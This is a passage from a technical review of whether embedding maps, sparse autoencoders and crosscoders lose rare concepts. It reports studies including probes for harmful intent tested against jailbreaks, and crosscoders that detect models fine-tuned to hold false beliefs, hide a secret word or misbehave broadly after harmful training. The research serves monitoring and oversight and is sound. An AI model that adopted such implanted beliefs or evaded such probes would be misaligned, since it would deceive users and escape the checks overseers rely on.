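In *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* (2020), Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues cite the contrast between 50.6% and 1.5% as evidence that these methods fail on rare forms. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the future and conditional forms are at least as rare as the imperative and score more than 20 times as high. Spelling is a likelier cause. The French word *perdez* means both "you lose" and "lose!", but it has only one vector. Spanish uses *perdéis* for the first meaning and *perded* for the second. A lookup that returns *perdéis* has found a good translation, but it is marked wrong when the expected answer is the imperative. If spelling is the cause, the source vectors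 never contained the distinction, so no map could have preserved it. Czarnowska and colleagues suggest that shared spellings may affect the quality of the vectors, but they did not test this.

Another experiment restricted the search to forms of the correct word, so the lookup only had to find the right ending. Precision rose from 47.8% to 78.0% for French to Spanish and from 25.7% to 79.3% for Russian to Slovak. Verbs in these languages often have more than 60 forms, so guessing cannot explain such scores. The mapped vectors must have kept much of the grammatical information, even where the full search returned a wrong word. The rarest kinds of verb form remained difficult.

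The 2020 paper avoids mapping rare forms. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, translates that, and uses a separate model to add the ending. This improved accuracy by an average of 19% over the previous best method across six language pairs.

### Noisy vectors or a faulty map?

A word that occurs only a few times in the training text gets a vector that depends heavily on which sentences contain it. The vector for its translation depends just as heavily on a different set of sentences. If this explains the failures, the map has not lost anything, because the source vector never contained reliable information about the word's meaning.

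Results from Mikolov and colleagues fit this explanation. They translated from English to Spanish with vectors trained on corpora of two sizes and always fitted the map on the 5,000 most frequent words. Their precision at 5 was:

| Training text | Words ranked 5,000–6,000 | Words ranked 15,000–19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Several billion words | 75% | about 60% |
| 575 million English and 84 million Spanish words | 51% | 25% |

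With less text, precision fell by about a third for the common words and by more than half for the rarer words. However, less text also worsens the seed words' vectors, which in turn worsens the map, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, removed the difference between languages by mapping English to English. They trained one set of vectors on the English Wikipedia and others on samples of different sizes, then checked whether the map matched each word with itself. The score became perfect at 1 million sentences for frequent words and at 5 million for words ranked between 20,000 and 50,000 in frequency. So an orthogonal map can match these rarer words perfectly when the vectors are trained on enough text. But the rarest words that Czarnowska and colleagues examined were far rarer than any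 in this test. The texts also overlapped, so the two sets of vectors shared some chance features, which makes matching easier.

Huang, Cai and Church (2020), in *Improving Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Frequency Words*, also mapped English to English, but between vectors trained on Wikipedia and vectors trained on a web crawl. They sorted 500,000 shared words into 50 frequency bands and drew equal numbers of seed words from each band, so the fit gave rare and common words the same weight. Precision still fell sharply in the rare bands, and increasing the seed dictionary from 10,000 to 300,000 pairs barely helped. A shortage of rare words in the map's training data was therefore not the main problem in this experiment.

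The map was orthogonal, so it cannot have merged the rare words either. The unconstrained maps that Mikolov and colleagues trained in 2013 could have merged them. Their best English-to-Spanish result on the smaller corpora used 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish vectors, so the matrix sends at least 600 dimensions of the English space to zero. They did not examine which distinctions lay in those dimensions.

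To test whether the mapped vectors still contained the right answers, Huang and colleagues kept the same vectors and map but replaced the nearest-neighbour search used to look up translations. That search often returns *hubs*, target vectors that lie close to many mapped vectors. Huang and colleagues found more hubs among rare words. Their replacement translates all the test words together and requires every target word to come up equally often.

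Suppose three source words should translate to $a$, $b$ and $h$, and the mapped vectors have these cosine similarities to the candidates:

| Correct translation | Similarity to $a$ | Similarity to $b$ | Similarity to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| $b$ | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| $h$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour search returns $h$ for all three words and gets one right. If each candidate can be used only once, the assignment with the highest total similarity is the correct one, with a total of $0.60 + 0.58 + 0.90 = 2.08$.

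The new lookup raised precision substantially, most of all for rare words. The mapped vectors therefore still held enough information to identify the translation of every word it recovered, although that information may lie in the whole set of vectors rather than in any single one. Huang and colleagues also tried keeping the old lookup and refitting the map with a loss that penalises wrong words for being too close. This also helped rare words, though less than the new lookup did, so the least-squares fit had caused some of the errors. Between English and French and between English and Finnish, both changes produced gains that were spread more evenly across word frequencies.

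Words that still fail under a better lookup may have noisy vectors, or the two spaces may differ around those words in a way that no rotation can capture. An experiment could test this by deleting most occurrences of some frequent words from the training text, retraining the vectors and fitting the map on the other words. If the words made rare this way failed as often as naturally rare ones, noise alone could explain the failures.

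### A frequency effect without a learned map

Rare words can be harder to translate even when there is no map to blame. KhudaBukhsh, Palakodety and Mitchell (2020), in *Discovering Bilingual Lexicons in Polyglot Word Embeddings*, trained a single embedding model on a mixture of two languages. They translated each word by taking the nearest word of the other language in the same space. The table gives their results on proceedings of the European Parliament, with precision at 1 followed by precision at 5:

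| Direction | Most frequent 5% of source words | Next 5% | Remaining 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 61% / 79% | 50% / 70% | 17% / 26% |
| English to German | 43% / 68% | 39% / 65% | 13% / 19% |
| Spanish to English | 26% / 58% | 28% / 52% | 24% / 33% |
| German to English | 15% / 38% | 12% / 34% | 22% / 28% |

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues conclude that word frequency matters when English is the source language but not when it is the target. Their precision at 1 results support this, but with English as the target, precision at 5 is still lower for rare words than for frequent ones, falling from 58% to 33% for Spanish to English and from 38% to 28% for German to English. For frequent words, the correct English word was often among the five nearest but not the nearest.

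Rare words were translated less accurately in both directions in their collections of YouTube comments, which mix English with Hindi written in Latin letters. In comments about COVID-19, precision at 1 fell from 29% for the most frequent Hindi words to 7% for the rarest, and from 31% to 5% for English words. Misspellings and contractions made the rare words harder for the annotators to judge, so some of this drop may come from the evaluation.

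In another test, they added rarer words to the list of candidate translations. They normally considered only target words that occurred at least 100 times, but here they lowered the threshold to 10 for a set of source words that the method had translated perfectly. Precision at 1 dropped from 100% to 38% because other words were now closer than the correct translations, but a correct translation was still among the ten nearest words for 91% of the source words.

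### Translating between text-embedding models

Recent work applies the same idea to models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between two such models without paired examples. It trains small networks to map vectors into a shared space and out again. The loss is lower when the translated vectors resemble real vectors of the target model, preserve the similarities between texts, and match the original vectors when translated back. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) returns to linear transformations for this kind of alignment.

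Jha and colleagues do not report results by how rare a text or topic is. They trained vec2vec on Wikipedia-based questions and answers and tested it on similar text and on hospital records. Each translated vector had to match the right text among 8,192 candidates:

| Models | Mean cosine similarity, similar text | Correct match | Mean cosine similarity, hospital records | Correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
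| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |

Between the first two rows, the average similarity hardly changes, but the ability to identify a text almost disappears. These rows differ in subject matter, so the comparison doesn't test rarity. Hospital records may also resemble one another more than general questions do, so an error of the same size could more easily lead to the wrong record. The third row shows that GTE's own vectors are distinct enough to tell the records apart. The failure in translating from Granite to GTE must therefore come from the Granite vectors or the translation, and a probe trained on both sides could help show which.

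The paper's evidence on rare concepts is a single example. Jha and colleagues report that translation preserved the meaning of "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition absent from the training data. The hospital records have 2,673 disease labels, few of which occur in the training data. After translation from Granite to GTE, a correct label was among the ten nearest for 36% of records, compared with 76% when Granite encoded both the records and the labels. Without a breakdown by disease, we cannot tell from these averages whether accuracy fell most for the rarest conditions.

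## Do sparse autoencoders and crosscoders keep rare concepts?

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test of rarity than maps between embedding models. Researchers can list concepts, count how often each one occurs in text, and check which of them have a latent of their own. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, the language model mentioned earlier. They trained their autoencoders to minimise

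$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big],$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on the vector $x$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. The penalty does the same job as the TopK rule described earlier.

### How a limit on active latents affects rare concepts

Take a concept whose direction is perpendicular to all others and which has size $a$ wherever it occurs. If it has its own latent, with a decoder vector of length 1, the loss from this concept on such an input is

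$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

A concept smaller than $\lambda/2$ therefore stays switched off, whether it is common or rare. For a larger one, having a latent saves $(a - \lambda/2)^2$ on each input that contains the concept. If the concept occurs in a share $p$ of the inputs, the average saving is

$$p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

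The penalty therefore removes small concepts on each input, and frequency determines which of the remaining concepts get a latent. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, a latent for a concept found in one token in 100 lowers the average loss by 0.0225. For a concept found in one token in 10 million, the reduction is 100,000 times smaller. A dictionary with no spare latents will leave that concept out unless it is very large where it occurs.

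The TopK rule can prevent a latent from learning a rare concept during training. A latent normally receives a gradient from the reconstruction error only on inputs where it is among the $K$ most active. A latent that could learn a rare concept starts out pointing in a random direction, and on the few inputs that contain the concept, it competes with latents that already fit frequent concepts well. If it never ranks among the top $K$, it does not learn at all. Rare latents also learn more slowly than frequent ones even when they are active.

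### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

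Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance.

To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase naming it and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it. A person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any of the five explanations.

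Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The search may have missed some, since a borough's latent could have ranked below the five they checked. Listing the boroughs also doesn't prove that the model's middle layer has a separate direction for each.

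They then measured the effect of frequency on 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have that 50% chance.

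We would expect roughly this from Michaud and colleagues' allocation argument. If a dictionary covers the $N$ most frequent concepts and frequencies follow Zipf's law, the frequency of the rarest concept it covers is proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about a link with Zipf's law.

The count of live latents is uncertain for very rare concepts. A latent that responds every time its concept appears, once in 12 million tokens, has about a 43% chance of staying at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of the "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may therefore respond to very rare concepts. This can't explain the result for the smallest dictionary, where the threshold is near one in a million, so the sample would contain about ten occurrences.

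It is also unclear whether the gap comes from the autoencoders' training data or from the model's. The autoencoders were trained on a mixture of text similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so concepts that were rare in their training data were also rare in the model's. The model may represent such concepts less distinctly, in which case the autoencoders aren't the only cause of the gap.

In larger dictionaries, some of the extra latents divide existing concepts into narrower ones, and others represent new concepts. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven with narrower meanings. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

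A reconstruction can keep a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that several latents can specify a concept together. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to identify New York City. Someone who reads the latents' labels one at a time would find no entry for the city, but a linear probe on the reconstructed vector might detect it easily. In the terms used earlier, whether the distinction has collapsed can depend on how it is read. A probe can test whether the reconstruction keeps the concept, which a count of latents cannot do.

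### Probes for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Google had tuned for chat, and passed them through sparse autoencoders. They trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions.

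The training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, added text meant to make a model comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

For the harder test, they used different collections of prompts, including harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. They also used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that had not appeared in training. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 prompts in the harder test. The table shows the AUC of the probe on the original activations and how much lower the AUC was for probes on reconstructions:

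| Prompts | AUC, original activations | Drop, standard autoencoder | Drop, autoencoder fine-tuned on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Different collections and jailbreaks | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On prompts like those in training, the reconstruction seemed to lose almost nothing. On the harder test, the AUC of the probe on the reconstructions fell to about 0.95, which means it would rank a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one in the wrong order about one time in 20. The probe on the original activations would do so about one time in 1,000.

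The result from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues shows that a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests on both kinds of prompt in the original activations became less reliable after reconstruction. They conclude that the autoencoder discards relevant information, which is plausible, but their test does not establish a collapse. An AUC of 0.95 is far above chance, and they trained the probes only on the first kind of prompt. A probe trained on reconstructions of the harder prompts might find a different direction that still separates harmful from harmless requests.

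They also trained probes that used only a few latents. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents could, but on the harder test they did worse than ordinary probes on the original activations. The team offers four possible reasons:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, even for a perfect dictionary.
- It may be a simple combination, but the autoencoder did not learn those concepts cleanly.
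- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns in the training prompts just as well as the real signs of harmful intent.

They suspect a mixture of explanations. A shortage of latents for rare concepts would fall under the third, but they did not measure how often the autoencoder had seen harmful requests. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chats reduced the drop only from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, even repeated many times, did not significantly improve the probes. If the autoencoder had seen too few harmful requests, adding those prompts should have helped, although the team warns that noise may have hidden a small effect.

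After these and other disappointing results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on a much wider range of tasks. Its 113 datasets included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by an AI. For each dataset, the researchers trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with five kinds of probe trained on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B.

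They then simulated a researcher who picks whichever probe does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, adding the latent-based probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. Adding them also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. The rare-class test varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but only in the data used to train and test the probes. The autoencoder had already been trained, so the test does not measure what happens to concepts that are rare in the autoencoder's own training data.

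A dictionary can cover a concept and still detect it poorly. In one case, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, a failure that testing only in English would have missed.

These probes use selected latents instead of the whole reconstruction, so a poor result may mean that the information is spread over other latents. The experiments measure how useful a short list of latents is, which matters to someone who wants a readable monitor. The DeepMind test is better evidence about lost information because it uses whole reconstructions.

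Better average reconstruction has not reliably produced better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probe performance. In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels note that newer designs have lower reconstruction error at the same number of active latents. They conclude that this error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

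### Errors that rarity does not explain

Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to their probes, even though their largest dictionary had about 60 times as many latents as their smallest. Allowing more latents to be active at once helped more. If missing latents for rare concepts were the main problem, larger dictionaries should have steadily reduced it. These findings don't contradict the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, because Kantamneni and colleagues did not choose their datasets for rarity, and even a small dictionary may cover common concepts.

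*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits the reconstruction error vector in three open language models into a part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and a remainder. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed. The predictable part shrank, so Engels and colleagues argue that it contains the concepts not yet in the dictionary. Adding latents for rarer concepts would then reduce only the predictable part of the error.

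Larger dictionaries also had the most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. Missing rare concepts could explain this, since dictionaries of every size tested could all fail on a token about a very rare subject. But it would also happen if some activations have a structure that a sum of a few directions cannot reproduce.

Even a frequent concept can fail to activate its own latent. In a problem known as *feature absorption*, a latent that responds to most words beginning with S might stay at zero on "short", because a latent for that particular word has taken over its role. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, explain this by the limit on active latents. Suppose the vector for "short" contains the general concept at size 3 and a perpendicular part, specific to the word, at size 4. Two separate latents reproduce the vector with a total activation of $3 + 4 = 7$. A single latent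 that points along the combined direction needs only

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5.$$

The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty is lower. Under the TopK rule, the combined latent also frees a place for another concept. This advantage applies to every occurrence of "short", however common or rare the word is. The gap develops in the latent for the general concept, which is the more frequent of the two.

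A linear probe on the reconstruction would still detect that "short" begins with S, because absorption leaves the reconstructed vector unchanged. Absorption therefore misleads people or monitors that rely on a single latent, and it does not show up in the reconstruction error.

Jin and colleagues added a penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept. They tested it on dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller open model, and averaged the results over five training runs. Their measure of absorption fell from 0.191 to 0.066, while their score for how well the reconstruction preserved the language model's predictions barely changed, from 0.962 to 0.963. The dictionaries trained without the penalty therefore had about three times as much absorption, even though they preserved predictions almost equally well.

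Larger dictionaries can also make individual latents less reliable. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied autoencoders for two families of image models. They made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off when it changed. As dictionaries grew, latents corresponded better to people's labels across a dataset but tended to respond less reliably to the changed attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, but a smaller dictionary may have no latent for a rare concept.

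### Why crosscoders favour shared concepts

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, set out the original crosscoder loss. It adds up an autoencoder loss for each of the two models, $A$ and $B$, with the same latent activations $f_i(x)$ in both:

$$L = L_A + L_B, \qquad L_m = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x_m - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_{i,m}\|\Big].$$

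Suppose a concept occurs in a share $p$ of the inputs and has size $a$ in each model that represents it. Without the penalty, a latent for a concept that both models represent lowers the average loss by $2pa^2$, and a latent for a concept that only one model represents lowers it by $pa^2$. A concept found in one model must therefore be twice as frequent as a shared one, or about 1.4 times as large, for its latent to lower the loss by the same amount. The penalty doesn't change the two-to-one ratio, because it counts a shared latent twice.

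Many recent crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs. This can make the crosscoder even more likely to lose concepts found in only one model. In a common design, each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs before it selects the largest. If only one encoder responds to a concept, averaging halves that encoder's output. Training can compensate by learning larger encoder weights, but this requires enough examples of the concept.

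Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is especially difficult. The two versions share most concepts, and the difference that matters may be small, occur on few inputs and involve a concept that only one version has.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this preference on artificial data in which they knew every concept. Of the 2,048 concepts, 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. All the crosscoder designs they tried learned these concepts later than the shared ones. They then reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that latents reserved for one model could not contribute to the other's reconstruction. This design found more of the 102 concepts, especially with small dictionaries, and learned them sooner. It also usually labelled more concepts wrongly as exclusive.

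They also compared two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The standard crosscoder and the one with reserved latents both explained 81.7% of the variance. The standard crosscoder had a single latent for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, which affected Qwen's answers. The crosscoder with reserved latents had a similar latent, plus others for narrower subjects, including Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. It also had one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

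Chance may explain part of this difference. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the new design with three random seeds, they found the broad latent in all three runs but the narrower ones and the American one in only two. They add that most latents exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

Chaudhari and colleagues also report that a standard crosscoder overstates what two models have in common. It classed many latents as shared although their decoder vectors for the two models were nearly perpendicular. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team trained the two models separately, and separately trained networks can represent the same concept in unrelated directions.

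### Ten models with a known change

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested crosscoders on ten models fine-tuned to acquire a specific behaviour. Because they knew the behaviour, they could check whether each crosscoder's dictionary contained a latent for it.

Two models had learned false information from invented documents, which claimed that Kansas voters had accepted a ban on abortion and gave incorrect advice on baking cakes. A third gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. A fourth had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The other six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and then misbehaved more broadly.

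The new crosscoder differs from the standard one in three ways:

1. It reserves 80% of the latents for differences between the models and 20% for shared concepts. The shared latents get a larger allowance of active places.
2. Its training data include answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process every answer, so the data contain more of the text in which their behaviour differs.
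3. It adds a loss on the difference between the two models' vectors.

If $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{ft}}$ are the vectors of the original and the fine-tuned model, the added loss is

$$\big\|(x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2,$$

where $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the decoders and $z_\Delta$ contains only the latents reserved for differences. Subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common. Suppose each model's vectors have a variance of 100, and fine-tuning adds a behaviour that contributes 0.01 to the average squared difference between them. Leaving out the behaviour costs 0.005% of the combined variance of 200. If nothing else has changed, however, it accounts for the entire difference between the models.

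Kassem and colleagues looked for the behaviour in the three latents whose decoder vectors were longest for the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They added each latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, and observed the answers. They then read the texts that activated the latent most strongly. They counted a crosscoder as successful on a model if both checks pointed to the trained behaviour.

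In the cake experiment, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Adding the latent's vector made it agree. For the models trained on harmful advice, one latent increased or reduced misbehaviour and another controlled how often the model refused requests. The result for cats was less clear, because adding the latent's vector to the original model on unrelated prompts increased talk of animals in general.

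Kassem and colleagues compared their method with three other crosscoders. Two used BatchTopK with an average of 200 or 400 active latents, and the third, called DSF, designated in advance some latents as shared.

| Trained behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
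| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere in the paper, they credit the version with 200 active latents with four successes instead of five.

A method designed to find small differences might also invent them. A check on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B found no clear false differences. Among the latents reserved for differences, one copy's share of the combined decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths.

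### Equal explained variance, different latents

According to Kassem and colleagues, the explained variance of their crosscoder was typically within one or two percentage points of the others. They report figures for eight of the ten models, and some gaps are larger. These are four of the eight:

| Model | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 72.65% | 72.65% | 69.53% | 77.73% |
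| Kansas vote | 72.26% | 73.04% | 69.53% | 77.73% |
| Risky financial advice, Llama | 80.46% | 80.07% | 79.29% | 81.64% |
| Secret word | 76.17% | 75.39% | 74.21% | 79.29% |

The comparison is clearest in the cake model, where Delta-Crosscoder and DSF explained the same share of the variance, but only Delta-Crosscoder had a latent that controlled the false belief. BatchTopK with 400 active latents explained five percentage points more of the variance and still had no such latent. In all eight models, that version explained at least as much variance as Delta-Crosscoder, yet it found the fewest behaviours of any method, so choosing a crosscoder by explained variance would have meant choosing the worst one for this purpose.

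The reported percentages are also too coarse to reveal a rare loss. Each is a multiple of 1/256, truncated to two decimal places, which suggests that the software calculated them in a low-precision number format. Two crosscoders with the same reported percentage could therefore differ by up to about 0.4 percentage points. In the calculation above, leaving out the behaviour changed the percentage by only 0.005 points.

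One such pair is enough to prove that high explained variance does not guarantee a latent for an important behaviour. The comparison between Llama and Qwen supports the same conclusion, subject to the reservation about random seeds. In both cases, the standard crosscoders may still have kept the behaviour in their reconstructions, spread across several latents. Training a probe to distinguish the fine-tuned model's reconstructed vectors from the original model's could test this, but researchers would also need to check that the difference it found was the behaviour in question.

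The ten models also don't show how much rarity contributed. Kassem and colleagues describe the changes from fine-tuning as both rare and small, but did not vary one while holding the other fixed. Their method changes the dictionary, the training text and the loss at once. The added loss had a weight of only 0.005, because larger values made the reconstruction worse. The reserved latents and the extra text may therefore explain much of the result.

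Even without a dictionary, the original activations held usable evidence of trained behaviours that the standard crosscoders failed to isolate. Kassem and colleagues compared their results with published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, a method in which an AI agent examines the differences between the two models' activations and questions the models about what it finds. The Lens scored about the same as their method on false facts, harmful advice and the secret word, and better on the preference for cats.

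## How can a lost distinction be found, especially one that nobody has labelled?

Two probes can test whether a map has lost a category, provided someone can name the category and label some cases of it. If nobody has thought of the category, the first step is to search the data for groups worth testing.

### Testing a known category

Suppose a radiologist can recognise the dangerous subtype. The test then has five steps:

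1. Collect scans that show the subtype and an equal number of other abnormal scans, from the same hospitals and machines if possible.
2. Split the patients into a training set and a test set, so that no patient contributes scans to both.
3. Record two vectors for each scan, the sender's vector $u$ and the mapped vector $T(u)$.
4. Rescale the entries of both kinds of vector to equal variance. Then train one linear probe on each kind, with the same scans and the same method of choosing the weight penalty.
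5. Compare the accuracy of the two probes on the test scans.

The rescaling makes it less likely that a weight penalty stops the second probe from using a difference that the map has only shrunk.

Of the four faults described at the start, only a merger makes the first probe succeed and the second fail. If both probes succeed, an interchange intervention shows whether the output depends on the part of the vector that separates the two groups. The intervention swaps that part between two scans and reruns the later layers.

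A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. With 2,048 numbers per scan, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on 120 training scans, so its training accuracy is uninformative. With so few scans, it may also miss a difference that more data would reveal. One check is to train the second probe on a quarter, then half, then all of the training scans. If its test accuracy is still rising when it reaches the full set, it is too early to call the result a collapse.

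The test scans should also include some from a hospital whose scans were not used in training. The harmful-intent probes described earlier seemed to lose almost nothing until they were tested on unfamiliar prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes when examples were few, classes were unequal in size, labels were wrong, or inputs differed from the training data. A probe for a rare disease may have all four problems at once.

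### How many cases the test needs

If the subtype makes up 0.1% of scans, a random test set of 1,000 scans contains no case at all with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If one scan in 1,000 shows the subtype, about 3,000 random scans give a 95% chance of at least one case, but one case is too few to estimate the error rate. If a hospital wants 95% confidence that a system errs on fewer than 5% of subtype scans, it needs at least 59 cases, all handled correctly. A system with a 5% error rate would handle $n$ cases without a mistake with probability $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. Finding 59 cases by random sampling takes about 59,000 scans on average, and about 72,000 are needed for a 95% chance of finding that many.

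| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails | Random scans needed on average, if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good system can easily fail a test this small. A system with a true error rate of 2% would get through 59 cases without a mistake only 30% of the time.

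Comparing probes requires a similar number of cases. On 59 scans of the subtype and 59 others, a probe that guesses at random will often score anywhere between 41% and 59%. A score of 55% on the mapped vectors could therefore mean that the distinction is completely lost, or that a weak signal remains that a larger test would confirm. Training the probes requires additional, separate cases.

Few teams can label 60,000 scans to find 60 cases, so they have to look for cases deliberately, for example by searching medical records or asking a specialist clinic. Deliberate searches can still fail to find enough cases. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues needed photographs that matched 180 written descriptions. They ranked photographs with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and checked the best matches by hand. They found fewer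 than 15 matching photographs for 44 of the descriptions.

Cases that come from a deliberate search may also be unrepresentative. Records tend to contain the cases that doctors recognised, and a clinic's scans may share a machine or a treatment. A probe could then learn to detect the clinic instead of the disease. A shared context can also hide a network's errors. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) took waterbirds that had appeared on water in the Waterbirds photographs, cut them out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Networks classified 93.2% of them correctly on other water backgrounds but only 40.6% on land. Tests using only waterbirds on water would have missed this failure.

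### Searching for unknown categories

*Slice discovery* methods search for a subgroup, or slice, of examples that have something in common and on which a model does badly. The k-means search on X-rays described earlier was a simple version. Most later methods also group examples by their position in some network's representation, but they use the model's mistakes when forming the groups.

Domino, a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, has three steps. It first computes a vector $z_i$ for each example with an outside model such as CLIP. It then assumes that each example belongs to one of several slices $j$, and fits the slices by maximising

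$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma},$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction of the model under test. A large $\gamma$ favours slices whose members share the same kind of mistake, while a small one favours slices whose members look alike. Finally, Domino averages the vectors in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text vector best matches the remainder. For a bird detector that mistakes empty skies for birds, that phrase might be "sky".

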